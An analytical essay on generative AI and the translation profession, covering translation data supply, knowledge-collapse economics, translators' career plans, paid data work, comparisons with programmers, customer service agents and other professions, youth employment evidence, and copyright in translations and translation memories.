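If 10% of the stock of human translation goes out of date each year and translators add 1.9 million new words a year, the stock can meet any need up to 19 million words. If only 2% went out of date each year, even software that needed 100 million words would do just under 90% of the work in the long run.

Growth in total volume would keep human translators at 10 million words a year under 90% automation only if clients ordered ten times as much translation as before. The model also overstates human work by assuming that people translate the same share of the extra orders as of the old ones. Much of the extra volume is text that nobody would have paid a person to translate, like most of the pages that go through the European Commission's eTranslation. If the machine translated all the extra orders, 90% automation would leave humans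 with 1 million words instead of 1.9 million.

The need for new human translation seems to be low for high-resource languages, judging by the experiments with BLOOM and TranslateGemma. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly existing translations go out of date. Canada's Translation Bureau has a large corpus, and its professionals' output in 2025–26 equalled about 3% of it (6% if the corpus figure counts both languages). So even after a steep fall in human output, the bureau's stock of useful translations is still growing unless more than 3% to 6% of it goes out of date each year. That seems unlikely for most government prose, though it could easily happen with slang or product names.

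### Who pays for future training data?

A client pays for a translation it can use now. If the translation also improves future software, most of that benefit goes to other people. Economists call this side effect a positive externality, and markets usually produce too little of goods that have one.

Suppose a printer maker can have its scanner manual translated from scratch for €290 or post-edited for €161. The company values the better German at €100, less than the €129 difference, so it chooses post-editing. If a translation from scratch would also have been worth €50 more to future users of translation software, the total benefit of €150 would have justified the extra cost, but nobody offers the printer maker the €50.

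Some buyers do have a reason to count this benefit. An agency, for example, can earn money by selling its translation memories. The Translation Bureau produces translations and trains its own tool on them, yet it plans to cut a quarter of its positions. This may be because its income comes from departments that pay for today's texts, or because the bureau gains very little from adding another million words to an archive of 8 billion.

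The €50 in the example may be far too high for English and German, because a 2,000-word manual adds almost nothing to a model already trained on millions of translations. The externality is real in principle, but it would justify paying for much more human translation only where data are scarce or go out of date quickly.

### Knowledge collapse in economic theory

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) is the best-known formal version of this worry, though it concerns human knowledge as a whole. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People who work on a case learn about it and also add a little to general knowledge, which everyone can use. AI that advises on the case gives them less reason to make the effort, so they contribute less to general knowledge.

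Translation has a similar by-product, since a translator who solves a problem for one client also leaves an example that others can learn from. In the economists' model, each person's contribution is so small that nobody considers it when deciding how hard to work. That assumption fits freelance translators working to deadlines reasonably well.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure general knowledge by its precision, *X*, which is higher when people's estimates of the truth are closer to it. It changes from one period to the next as follows:

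1 ÷ X next period = 1 ÷ (X + new learning) + change in the world

If X and new learning add up to 4 and the change in the world is 0.05, X next period is 1 ÷ (1/4 + 0.05) = 3.33, which is a loss of 17%. If they add up to only 1, the loss is 5%. Precise knowledge therefore goes out of date faster than rough knowledge, whereas the translation model above uses a constant loss rate.

The more important difference is that, in the translation model, the software gets worse as the stock shrinks, and people return to human translators. Acemoglu and colleagues instead keep the accuracy of the AI's advice fixed and assume that advice on a particular case is useless to people without general knowledge. As general knowledge shrinks, people gain less from effort, so they make even less of it. This can continue until no general knowledge is left.

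Such a collapse requires effort to be extremely sensitive to reward. Under the model's formula for the cost of effort, a 10% fall in reward must reduce effort by more than a third when knowledge is close to zero. If people respond less strongly than that, some general knowledge always survives. Translators who need the income seem unlikely to cut their effort that much when rates fall, though clients might well be that sensitive to the price difference between a person and a machine.

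Acemoglu and colleagues also extend their model to include synthetic data. If synthetic data cannot fully replace what people learn, AI can still reduce general knowledge, but no longer to zero. This extension is more realistic for translation than the basic model, because developers already use synthetic translation pairs successfully.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the theory to a stock that loses a fixed share each period and gains from human effort, much like the translation model above. They point out that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds to better AI, and that the answer probably differs between fields. They also object that people may put the effort they save into other work that adds to shared knowledge. A translator who no longer translates printer manuals might translate a novel instead, giving a model more varied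 German to train on. The objection fails if the translator moves to a job that doesn't add to shared knowledge, such as selling property.

They are also concerned that a fall in contributions to a public website doesn't show whether people are producing less knowledge or just keeping it somewhere private. This matters for translation because developers increasingly commission data that never appears on the web.

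The economists propose that governments pause this kind of AI until knowledge recovers, then permanently cap its accuracy, according to the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper. A cap would make translations worse for many people who could never have afforded a human translator. Kallel and El Louadi think the proposal is politically infeasible and prefer better pooling of human knowledge, which also raises welfare in the original model. For translation, this could mean more public bodies releasing their archives, as the European Commission has done with some of its translation memories.

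Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the economists' model appears, makes one decision and disappears, so there are no older people to teach younger ones. Robbins argues that including them would change the results on when knowledge collapses. In translation, this protection against collapse depends on experienced translators staying in the trade and being willing to teach trainees.

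### Are translators planning to leave?

Several surveys have asked translators whether they expect to stay in the profession, but the results are difficult to compare because the questions differ. One survey comes from Mediterranean Editors and Translators (MET), an association whose members include many editors.

| Survey | Result |
|---|---|
| France, 2022 | 9% considering a career change; another 15% planning to make translation a smaller part of their work |
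| UK, 2024 | 66% expected to stay for at least five years |
| ELIS Research, 2025 edition | 23% of freelancers considering an end to freelancing |
| Bowker and Rodrigues, Quebec, late 2025 | 29.4% thinking of leaving because of AI; 17.8% undecided |
| MET | 14% of working members not close to retirement looking to leave the language sector |

The Quebec figure is the highest, and it comes from the only one of these questions that mentioned AI. It represents about 58 of 197 people. Most of these translators were very experienced, and some were probably close to retirement anyway. MET's lower figure excludes people about to retire, which may explain part of the difference. A freelancer in the European survey who stops freelancing might take a staff job and keep translating.

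Thinking about leaving is also much easier than leaving. A translator of 55 with a mortgage may have few alternatives that pay better.

So far, departures from the profession do not seem to be limiting the amount of new human translation. At the Translation Bureau, work has fallen much faster than the number of translators, so a shortage of translators cannot explain the drop. On freelance marketplaces, more people now compete for each job. If a tenth of underemployed translators left, the others could easily do their work. Departures would matter more if demand recovered later, as it does in the high-need case.

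### Will there be enough young translators?

The profession in Europe and Canada looks old. ELIS Research puts the average age in the European language industry in the forties and found very few people under 30, despite special efforts to reach them. Respondents answering for language companies had a median age of 55, though many were owners or managers.

In the Quebec survey, 18 of 186 respondents, or just under 10%, had worked as translators for five years or less. If translators entered the profession at a steady rate and stayed for 35 years, about 14% would be in that group. The gap suggests weak recruitment, but it could also arise because beginners are slower to join a professional association or less likely to answer a 45-minute questionnaire.

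Some parts of the profession still have younger translators. Mao and Zheng (2026), in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators’ Roles and Identities?*, surveyed 268 translators who use generative AI, with an average age of 36. About three-quarters worked between English and Chinese. The study recruited partly through LinkedIn and excluded people who do not use these tools, so it probably makes the profession look younger than it is. In MET's survey, 63% of respondents under 40 earned at least as much as two years earlier, and 26% were optimistic about their careers.

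New translators also need someone to train them. Bowker and Rodrigues asked whether AI had changed respondents' willingness to supervise students on work placements. Of the 48 people in a position to supervise, 13 were no longer willing, 10 were less willing, 18 were as willing as before and 7 were more willing. Nearly half had become more reluctant, although in a group this small, each person changes the result by about two percentage points.

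A few supervisors can affect many students, because the degrees that lead to certification in Quebec must include a placement. Students used to practise on simple, general texts, which clients now often give to a machine. A beginner who is slower than the software and needs advice costs the supervisor money, at least at first, while other employers may get the benefit once the student is good. This is another externality that existed long before AI, but AI makes it worse by removing the useful work that partly paid for the training.

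Public subsidies can reduce the problem. A Canadian programme for young people covers up to half the cost of a placement at a business and up to 70% at a non-profit. Universities can also set up simulated translation agencies where students do realistic jobs, though these require a lot of work from teachers. In Europe, industry experts and a network of universities have written guides for companies that might host trainees, according to the European Commission's *Language industry* page. None of these measures creates paid work for graduates.

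In the most prominent closure, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies at Monterey, California, one of the world's best-known schools for translators and interpreters, announced in 2025 that it would end its in-person graduate programmes in summer 2027. Fan Wenyang reports that many people see AI as the main cause, but AI translation can hardly be the whole explanation, because the institute is also ending its programmes in other subjects, such as nuclear nonproliferation.

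ELIS Research found a wider decline in student numbers in 2024, mainly in bachelor's programmes, and university staff expected it to continue. Master's programmes had not yet clearly shrunk, but they may later, because they recruit many of their students from bachelor's programmes. Students who had done an internship were much more pessimistic about finding work than those who had not.

*The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (Chartered Institute of Linguists, 2026) reports that fewer students in Britain are studying languages at school and university, and that some university departments have closed. It notes that interest in languages is stronger elsewhere, especially in multilingual regions, and that English-speaking countries are outliers. In Canada, Bowker and Rodrigues report falling enrolment in translation programmes, citing a May 2023 news report about suspended programmes at the University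 of Ottawa. ChatGPT was then only about six months old, so it is unlikely to have started that decline.

Fewer students today will mean fewer experienced translators in the 2030s. That could hurt translation software if it still needs a lot of new material by then, though developers have another way to get such material.

### Could developers simply buy the data?

The main argument against a future shortage is that developers can pay people to produce exactly the data they want, and already do. micro1's *Kurdish Language Expert*, a job advert online in June 2026, offers $40 to $95 an hour to translate, proofread and edit Kurdish text for AI training. Kurdish has far less digital text than German, and new human translation should be most valuable in languages like this.

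The pay varies enormously, even for people in one country. The Kurdish job is based in Turkey, and so are these two for Turkish:

- Scale AI advertised for Turkish writers at $3.24 to $4.51 an hour and listed "professional translator" among the helpful qualifications. The advert was online in 2024.
- Invisible Agency's *Turkish Language Specialist*, online in April 2026, offered contract work at $8 to $65 an hour.

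These are advertised rates, so they do not show what people earned or how many hours of work they got. The two later adverts offer more, but three adverts for different tasks are not enough to establish that pay is rising.

A large developer can buy a modest amount of translation cheaply. Ten thousand sentence pairs, enough to produce most of BLOOM's small improvement, contain about 200,000 words and would cost €18,000 at the median Belgian agency rate. Translating the same amount into Kurdish at 400 words an hour would take 500 hours and cost between $20,000 and $47,500 at micro1's rates, excluding the company's own fee. A developer could do this for a hundred languages for a few million dollars.

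Even the high-need case might be affordable. To keep the stock at 100 million words, a developer would have to buy the 8.1 million words a year that clients no longer order from human translators, which would cost about €730,000 a year at the Belgian rate. Doing this for 1,000 combinations of language and subject would cost about €730 million a year, so developers would probably pay for only the most profitable ones.

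In the high-need case, such purchases would replace the lost work, since clients and developers together would again order a total of 10 million words. In the low-need case, developers would have no reason to buy anything. Direct purchasing therefore protects the models in either case, but it protects translators only if the models need a lot of new translation. Current evidence suggests the models do not, at least for the languages in which most translators work.

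Estimates of the market for AI data cover many kinds of data besides translation. Slator's *Data-for-AI Report* estimates worldwide spending at about $9.3 billion in 2026 and $21.5 billion in 2031, and Slator expects much of the growth to come from testing models and from specialist data. Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of the data annotation industry*, which Scale AI commissioned, puts the American market for data annotation at between $2.7 billion and $5.0 billion in 2024. Both estimates are uncertain, since Slator calls its figures indicative and the American range is wide.

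Translation companies are entering this market too. Welocalize's *Delta Crateris*, an advert for freelancers to evaluate AI output in Turkish, describes a pool of more than 500,000 contributors at the company's data business. With a pool that large, a company can quickly find speakers of almost any language. Most contributors can't be working full-time, however, because half a million full-time workers at even $10 an hour would cost about $10 billion a year, more than Slator's estimate for the whole market.

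One weakness of such work is its uncertain duration. Scale AI's advert listed the duration only as variable, depending on the project. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker who spent two unpaid hours preparing for a project that never came, and who found few new tasks, with long pauses between them. Many others in Europe and the United States were not paid for training or meetings. One worker's experience does not show what is typical, but there seem to be no figures on how many months of work a translator can expect. Irregular jobs may supplement an income from translation, but they are unlikely to persuade a student to spend four years on a degree.

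Commissioned data usually belongs to the company that paid for it. If five developers each buy Kurdish translations and keep them private, they pay five times for similar material, and a university in Diyarbakır that wants to build its own system gets none of it. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, knowledge grows faster when more people share it, so private purchases add less to it than a public archive of the same size would.

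Finally, the professional translators whom developers hire mostly acquired their skills working for ordinary clients. If that market becomes too small to train beginners, developers will have to train people themselves or accept less experienced ones. For many tasks they may not mind. Scale AI also welcomed humanities students and copywriters, and a fluent speaker without professional training can often tell whether a sentence sounds natural. Finding a subtle mistake in a contract or a drug leaflet takes more experience, and developers most need reliable judges for such texts.

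## Do other knowledge workers face the same loop?

AI developers hire programmers, lawyers and doctors, as well as translators, to write and judge training examples. Yamada calls translators "a leading case of what every specialist profession will eventually face". The Financial Times raised the possibility that translators are instead "a special case", because hardly any other job is so similar to what a language model does.

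Yamada's own account of why translation suited AI so well partly supports that doubt. Each source text has a matching translation, quality is measurable, and a method that works for one pair of languages usually works for others. Illustration and medicine have these features only in part.

### Five tests

The table compares occupations on five questions. The first three are whether matched records of the work exist, whether developers can access them, and whether the output can be checked automatically. These determine how developers can build a model of the work. The other two, what work is left for people and how buyers respond to lower prices, determine what the model then does to jobs. The entries are rough judgements.

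| Occupation | Is past work stored as matched inputs and outputs? | Who holds the records? | Can software check the result? | What is left for people? | Do lower prices raise demand for human work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | Yes, sentence by sentence | Agencies, clients, public bodies, the open web | Roughly | Mostly post-editing | Too little to make up for the loss |
| Programmers | Often | Public websites and employers | Often, by running it | Design, review, running live systems | Apparently, so far |
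| Customer service agents | Yes, message by message | Employers | Partly | Unusual problems, upset customers | Probably little |
| Illustrators | Partly, as pictures with captions | The open web, publishers | No | Commissions where the artist matters | Unclear |
| Writers | Rarely | The open web, publishers | No | Reporting, personal voice | Unclear |
| Lawyers and doctors | Yes, but scattered | Firms and hospitals, in confidence | Rarely | Responsibility, judgement, personal contact | Possibly, where people now go without |

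The entry on automatic checks is the weakest for translators, because scoring programs can help train a model but still make serious mistakes. The entry on demand is based on bodies such as the European Commission, where the growth of machine translation has brought little extra work for human translators.

### How programmers' work becomes training data

Programmers publish much of their work. Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, keep a record of every change, usually with a note explaining it and often with a link to the bug report that prompted it. This gives AI developers something like a translation memory that pairs problems described in English with their solutions in code.

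Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, provides another set of pairs. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training data for Meta's LLaMA model included text from Stack Overflow's network of sites, as did The Pile, an open training collection. OpenAI signed a partnership with Stack Overflow in 2024. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, Stack Overflow holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers under licences that allow reuse with credit.

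The biggest difference between programming and translation is that a model that has learned from these examples can then improve by having its own code tested. Suppose the printer maker needs a function that converts paper sizes from inches to millimetres. A test runs the function on 8.5 inches and checks that the answer is 215.9. The developer has a model write many versions, runs the test on each, and adjusts the model to make it more likely to write versions like those that passed. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used this kind of training for its R1 model, released in January 2025.

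Even a weak model can find correct answers in this way. If each attempt has a probability *p* of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 2% chance of writing a correct function on each attempt, 100 attempts give it an 87% chance of at least one success. A person has to write the test that checks the attempts, but not the function itself. One test can grade any number of attempts, whereas a human example shows only one solution.

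Tests can also be misleading. A function that returns 215.9 whatever the paper size would pass a test that expects 215.9, so the developer needs several tests and some way to catch such shortcuts. Translation's equivalent, a scoring program, is still much less reliable, because nobody can run a German sentence to find out whether *Abdeckung* was the right word.

### The fall of Stack Overflow

New questions on Stack Overflow have almost stopped. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these monthly totals from the site's public database:

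| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (highest month) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number had already fallen by 47% from its peak when ChatGPT came out. Many programmers blame the site's moderators, who quickly closed questions as duplicates and could be harsh to beginners. That may explain the slow decline before 2022, but it is a poor explanation for the further 99% fall in less than four years.

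*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared posting on Stack Overflow with posting on its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics sites, where ChatGPT should have had less effect. It estimated that ChatGPT had reduced posting on Stack Overflow by 15.6%. Readers' votes on new posts hardly changed, so the posts that disappeared were probably not just the bad ones.

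The questions that remain are harder. Han and colleagues used AI to classify a sample of questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The easy questions disappeared mainly from subjects where the site already had a lot of material. Similarly, on freelance marketplaces, translation posts fell most for Western European languages.

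Stack Overflow's management finds the trend encouraging. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), a senior vice-president wrote that developers reported asking more advanced questions and visiting the site to verify AI's answers. But the number of advanced questions can fall sharply even as their share grows, if the total shrinks enough. If the whole site followed the proportions for Python, advanced questions fell by 86%, from about 16,000 in November 2022 to 2,200 in December 2025.

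The people best able to answer questions in online communities may be leaving too. A University of Auckland study followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

Unlike the freelancer who translated the printer manuals, the volunteers who wrote Stack Overflow's answers lost no wages when the number of questions fell. But the fall also meant less new public material of a kind that AI developers had used for training. If models needed a steady supply of such material, the damage should be easiest to see in programming.

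So far, the models have improved instead. In 2026 the Financial Times described experienced developers who spend little or no time writing code by hand. The old answers are still available, programmers continue to publish code, and models can practise against tests without new human solutions. A model can also read the manual for a new software version, run some code and learn from the error message.

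Something may still have been lost despite the improvement. Cornelißen considers it an open question whether documentation and code alone can make up for missing discussions of new frameworks, the ready-made components programmers build on. Readers of an old Stack Overflow answer could see its date and a comment warning that it no longer worked in a newer version. That information now tends to end up in one person's chat with an AI. The AI company may be able to learn from the chat if its terms and the user's settings permit, but other programmers can't read it. The supply of human knowledge may therefore have shrunk less than the public data suggest, while control of it has moved to the AI companies.

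### Why have programmers fared better than translators?

The Financial Times attributes the difference to which part of the job AI took over. Typing code was often the routine part of an experienced developer's job, and AI gives developers more time to decide what to build and to coordinate the people and AI agents that build it. For translators, the interesting part was finding the right way to express something, and post-editing leaves them checking the AI's output instead.

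Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) supports part of this account. Of the respondents who use AI coding tools, 73% use them daily. Developers mostly use AI to generate code in areas they already know (67%) and to find bugs (61%), and only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot software that customers depend on. These figures are shares of respondents, so they do not show how much of a typical program AI writes. The respondents also come largely from a site that many programmers have stopped using.

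Demand seems to have helped programmers as well. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from Stanford's SIEPR, reports early trials in which the coding assistant GitHub Copilot cut the time for a task by 56%. If AI saved that much time on the whole job, companies would need 2.3 times as much software to keep the same number of programmers busy. Another study in the review found gains of only 10% to 30%, which would require a much smaller increase.

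A company that can build software cheaply may start projects it would otherwise have abandoned, and someone has to specify and check each one. Clients also translate more texts when translation is cheap, but many publish the new ones without involving a translator. SIEPR reports that job advertisements for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations in the year to mid-2026. Employment in jobs that involve a lot of coding was still growing, though more slowly than before.

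Young programmers have done much worse than experienced ones, because AI now does the routine coding that employers used to give beginners. Experienced translators have had no such advantage over beginners, at least on freelance marketplaces.

Studies of individual firms conflict even for young programmers. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites one study that found slower hiring of junior staff at firms that adopted AI, and another that found firms that adopted Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. A growing firm might well buy Copilot and hire graduates without one causing the other.

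### Customer service agents and the copying of good practice

Customer service chats have nearly everything that made translation easy for AI to learn. Every customer message has a reply, the employer stores both, and the record often shows whether the problem was solved. The record is only a partial check, since a customer may stop replying because the advice worked or because they gave up.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave its agents an AI assistant trained on such records. During customer chats, the assistant suggested replies modelled on those of the most successful agents, and the agent could use, edit or ignore them. According to SIEPR, agents solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and novices and less skilled agents solved 30% more. The best agents were no faster, and the quality of their replies fell slightly.

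*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a paper on a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the earlier study as evidence that AI spread the practices of more capable agents to their colleagues. In Alibaba's customer service, the AI assistant may have disrupted how the top agents worked.

Suppose a novice used to solve two problems an hour and the best agent three. With the assistant, the novice solves 2.6 and the best agent still solves three, so the best agent's lead shrinks from one problem an hour to 0.4. An employer has less reason to pay extra for the best agent's skill, even though the assistant learned from it. This resembles the translators' complaint, except that the best agent's immediate competitors are colleagues using the software.

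The company may eventually have a supply problem too. When a new printer has an unfamiliar fault, the best agents are likely to find the solution first, and the assistant can spread it only afterwards. If the company stops rewarding these agents for finding solutions, they may leave or just accept the assistant's suggestions, and later records will contain fewer new solutions. But the company can see its own records and has good reason to keep a few experts. In the translation market, by contrast, a client who paid for an improvement would mostly benefit others.

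It also needs fewer agents for the same number of problems. If each agent solves 15% more an hour, the work takes 13% fewer hours (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87). Cheaper support may persuade some companies to offer more of it, but it won't give customers more problems to report. SIEPR finds that employment of young customer service workers has fallen notably since ChatGPT's release. Employers may therefore be most willing to stop hiring the same people the assistant helped most.

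### Illustrators and writers

An image generator is trained on pictures paired with captions. A caption such as "castle at sunset, oil painting" is a poor substitute for the client's brief to the artist, but it is enough to connect words with visual features, including those typical of a named artist. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, had become one of the most popular names in image-generation prompts. Users were asking for his style, which almost never happens to a commercial translator because hardly any client knows who translated a manual.

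Illustrators have a clearer complaint about imitation than most translators do, but the way translators' work became training data is better documented. Yamada notes that copyright generally protects specific works and not a style, which makes it hard for illustrators to get paid when their style is imitated.

Writers can be part of the loop without producing matched pairs of source text and translation, since language models learn mostly from ordinary text. A German journalist's article about printers now helps language models translate into German, even if nobody translates it.

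There is less evidence about other knowledge workers' incomes than about translators'. In the Society of Authors' survey of January 2024, about a quarter of illustrators said they had lost work because of generative AI, and 37% said it had reduced the value of their income. Both shares were somewhat lower than among translators. The survey relied on respondents' own explanations for their losses. Studies of online marketplaces also found falling demand for writing and image creation.

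Neither occupation has a test like the one for converting inches to millimetres. People disagree about which of two stories is better, and a model that learns to please the average reader may become bland. SIEPR describes an experiment in which AI helped less skilled writers produce better stories, but those stories were much more alike than stories people wrote alone. If such stories make up a growing share of later training data, models could lose variety, as they can when trained on machine translations.

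The case for a continuing need for human work is strongest in news reporting. A model can practise programming indefinitely, but it can't learn what a town council decided last night by practising. Someone has to attend the meeting or obtain the minutes. However, a few reporters could supply the facts for a very large number of AI-written articles, so this need doesn't guarantee that many reporters will keep their jobs.

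### Paying professionals to write training tasks

Doctors and lawyers also produce matched records. Hospitals store symptoms with diagnoses, and law firms store draft contracts with the corrected versions. Confidentiality keeps most of this material off the web, so AI developers now pay professionals for new examples.

OpenAI had 262 physicians help create HealthBench, a test released in 2025, by writing criteria for grading a model's replies in 5,000 health conversations. That October, Bloomberg reported that the company was paying more than a hundred former investment bankers $150 an hour to write tasks and build financial models.

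A lawyer might write a task in which a model has to read a forty-page lease and work out when the landlord may raise the rent. The lawyer also lists what a good answer must include, such as the correct clause and an exception hidden in an appendix. Another model can then use the list to mark thousands of attempts. This brings law a little closer to programming, where work can be checked by running the code, although a list of criteria is less reliable.

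These professionals know what they are contributing and agree on a price, so they don't have the main grievance about translation memories, that developers used old work for a purpose nobody had mentioned. But the fee goes to the person who writes the task, and someone else may lose the job. If an AI system learns to build financial models from a banker who has already left the industry, the job lost may be that of a graduate who would have started by building them.

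Regulation may slow this loop. Han and colleagues contrast software engineering with law and medicine, where licensing protects the profession from sudden disruption. Doctors and lawyers must also answer for their mistakes. SIEPR reports that an AI tool helped young lawyers work faster, while AI systems that write medical notes saved doctors only a little time and occasionally made errors that the doctors had to catch.

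### Translators in the wider economy

Economists usually study AI's effect across occupations by measuring exposure, the extent to which AI could do or speed up a job's tasks. In one common measure, explained by Meng and Chen, a task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need additional software to do so. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four of which count fully and two of which count half, has an exposure of 0.5.

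Translators are near the top of rankings of jobs by exposure to AI. In 2025, Microsoft researchers analysed conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot and ranked interpreters and translators first. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) uses a different measure and lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed. High exposure does not mean a job will disappear, since AI could make a mathematician more productive while leaving a proofreader without work.

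The best-known evidence on what has happened to exposed workers comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, followed millions of American employees from ChatGPT's release to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. The young workers in exposed occupations are therefore about 19% below where they would be if they had kept pace:

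0.89 ÷ 1.10 − 1 = −19%

A year earlier the gap was 15%. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them and was flat or rising where AI mostly assists them. Employment of home health aides, who have very little exposure to AI, has grown most among the young, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026).

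Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not regard this as proof that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they leave out technology firms and account for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Part of it also began before generative AI came into wide use, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

Meng and Chen made a similar comparison using public data up to September 2026. In employer records, young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell by about 16% relative to other jobs and older workers. In a household survey, it fell by 12%, but that figure shrank to 2%, too small to distinguish from zero, when they gave equal weight to every combination of occupation, state and month.

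They also found relative falls of about 15% and 18% after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, before language models like ChatGPT existed. In those recessions, employment in exposed jobs fell among both young and older workers, while recently it fell only among the young, which makes AI a more plausible cause this time. Still, employers could have reduced hiring for other reasons. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) notes that the European Central Bank and the OECD mostly blame young people's difficulties on the economic cycle and a long-running skills mismatch.

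Studies of workers of all ages have found little harm on average. SIEPR calculates that unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points from 2022 among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 among the least exposed. It also cites a large Danish study, which found that AI had changed workers' tasks but not yet their employment, hours or earnings.

*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) estimates that weekly earnings in exposed American occupations rose by $89 in 2010 prices. This figure may be too high. Before statistical adjustment, earnings rose by $105 in the more exposed half of occupations and about $60 in the rest, a difference of only $45. In April 2024, the survey's method of recording very high earnings also changed. Exposed occupations tend to be better paid, so the change could have raised their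 figures more than those of other occupations.

A finding that average employment has barely changed can be accurate even if young workers have lost many jobs. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in an occupation, losing a fifth of those jobs reduces its total employment by only 1.6%. Translators and interpreters hold fewer than one in 2,000 American jobs, so the national average would hardly change even if all their jobs disappeared. Payroll records also leave out freelancers.

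### A leading case or a special one?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment fell most among young workers who rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Employment grew among experienced workers who rely on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. A good translator's knowledge seems mostly tacit. For example, textbooks don't explain why one translator replaced Heath Ledger with Tom Cruise.

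Translation memories weakened that protection by recording thousands of such decisions beside the sentences that prompted them, so a model could imitate the decisions without anyone writing down the rules. Customer service chat records made it possible to imitate the best agents in the same way. Yamada's comparison is therefore more convincing for occupations whose daily work leaves a detailed record than for those in which the important part happens in conversation or by hand.

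The comparison fits programmers less well. Their work helped to train the models, but the models now depend on it less because code can be tested automatically. Demand for experienced programmers has also held up so far. An occupation can lose work to AI even if it hasn't supplied a large archive, because developers can pay a few experts to write tasks and marking criteria.

Translators were affected early because translation resembles what language models do. That resemblance is less useful for predicting who comes next, because models now also write code and answer customers' questions. How people are paid may matter more. Among employees in ADP's records, the effects have appeared in hiring, not base pay. Freelance translators have no salary to protect them, and an agency can switch to lower-paid post-editing with its next order. Copywriters and illustrators who sell their work piece by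 piece are exposed to the same kind of cut, so their experience is likely to be closer to translators' than a salaried programmer's or doctor's is.

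## What rights do translators have over training, and could they be paid?

Translators can own the copyright in their translations, but most commercial translators sign it over to the client or agency. If a developer later trains a model on the text, any legal claim usually belongs to somebody else. Contracts, collective licences or a levy could still bring translators some money, though probably little compared with what they earn from translating.

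### Who owns a translation?

In copyright law, a translation is a derivative work, meaning one based on an existing work. A publisher that wants to sell a German translation of an English novel needs permission from both the novelist and the translator. The translator's right covers the creative choices in the German text, of which there are thousands in a novel but hardly any in an instruction such as "Schalten Sie den Drucker aus" ("Switch off the printer").

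Yamada points out that commercial contracts usually transfer this right to the client. So the printer maker could sue a developer that copied its German manuals, but the freelancer who wrote them probably couldn't.

Even translators who keep their rights do not own their style, because copyright does not protect ideas, methods or manner. A translator may have a case if a model reproduces several pages of a translated novel word for word, but there is probably no infringement if it has only learned to break up long sentences and soften swear words as that translator does. Yamada argues that this kind of judgement is the core of a translator's professional value, and also what models learn from translators' work. The rule is still sensible, because if the first translator to write short, plain German sentences owned that style, every later translator would need permission to use it.

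### Who owns a translation memory?

Several parties can claim rights in a translation memory. In the printer example, the manufacturer owns the English text, the freelancer wrote the German, and the agency stored the pairs. Moorkens and Lewis explain that in countries such as France and Germany, the maker of a database may also have rights. These rights depend on originality or on a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. A freelancer who has maintained a translation memory for twenty years might qualify, but so might an agency that pays to store and check thousands of them.

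As far as Moorkens and Lewis knew in 2019, nobody had tested the ownership of translation data in court. Freelancers have a strong reason not to assert a right against an agency, because they risk losing both work and reputation. Moorkens and Lewis also warned that so many people might have a claim to the same training data that nobody could legally exploit it. At the time, the industry was ignoring these claims.

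### Japan and "appropriation without consumption"

Copyright developed mainly to stop people from copying, publishing and selling works without permission. A developer copies a text to train a model, but nobody has to read the copy. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act makes this difference decisive. It allows people to use works for purposes such as information analysis on three conditions:

- They are not using the work to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses.
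- They use no more of it than the purpose requires.
- They do not unreasonably harm the copyright holder's interests.

Yamada calls the result "appropriation without consumption". Printing a translated novel without permission infringes copyright because it gives people the novel to read. But Article 30-4 generally allows a company to use the novel solely as training data, even if the translator loses more work to the resulting model than they would to a pirated edition.

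The word "appropriation" fits only if the patterns in a translation belonged to the translator. A student who reads fifty translated novels to learn the craft also picks up patterns, and nobody expects the student to pay for them. Yamada's complaint is more convincing as an objection to scale, since no student can learn from thousands of translators at once and then compete with all of them.

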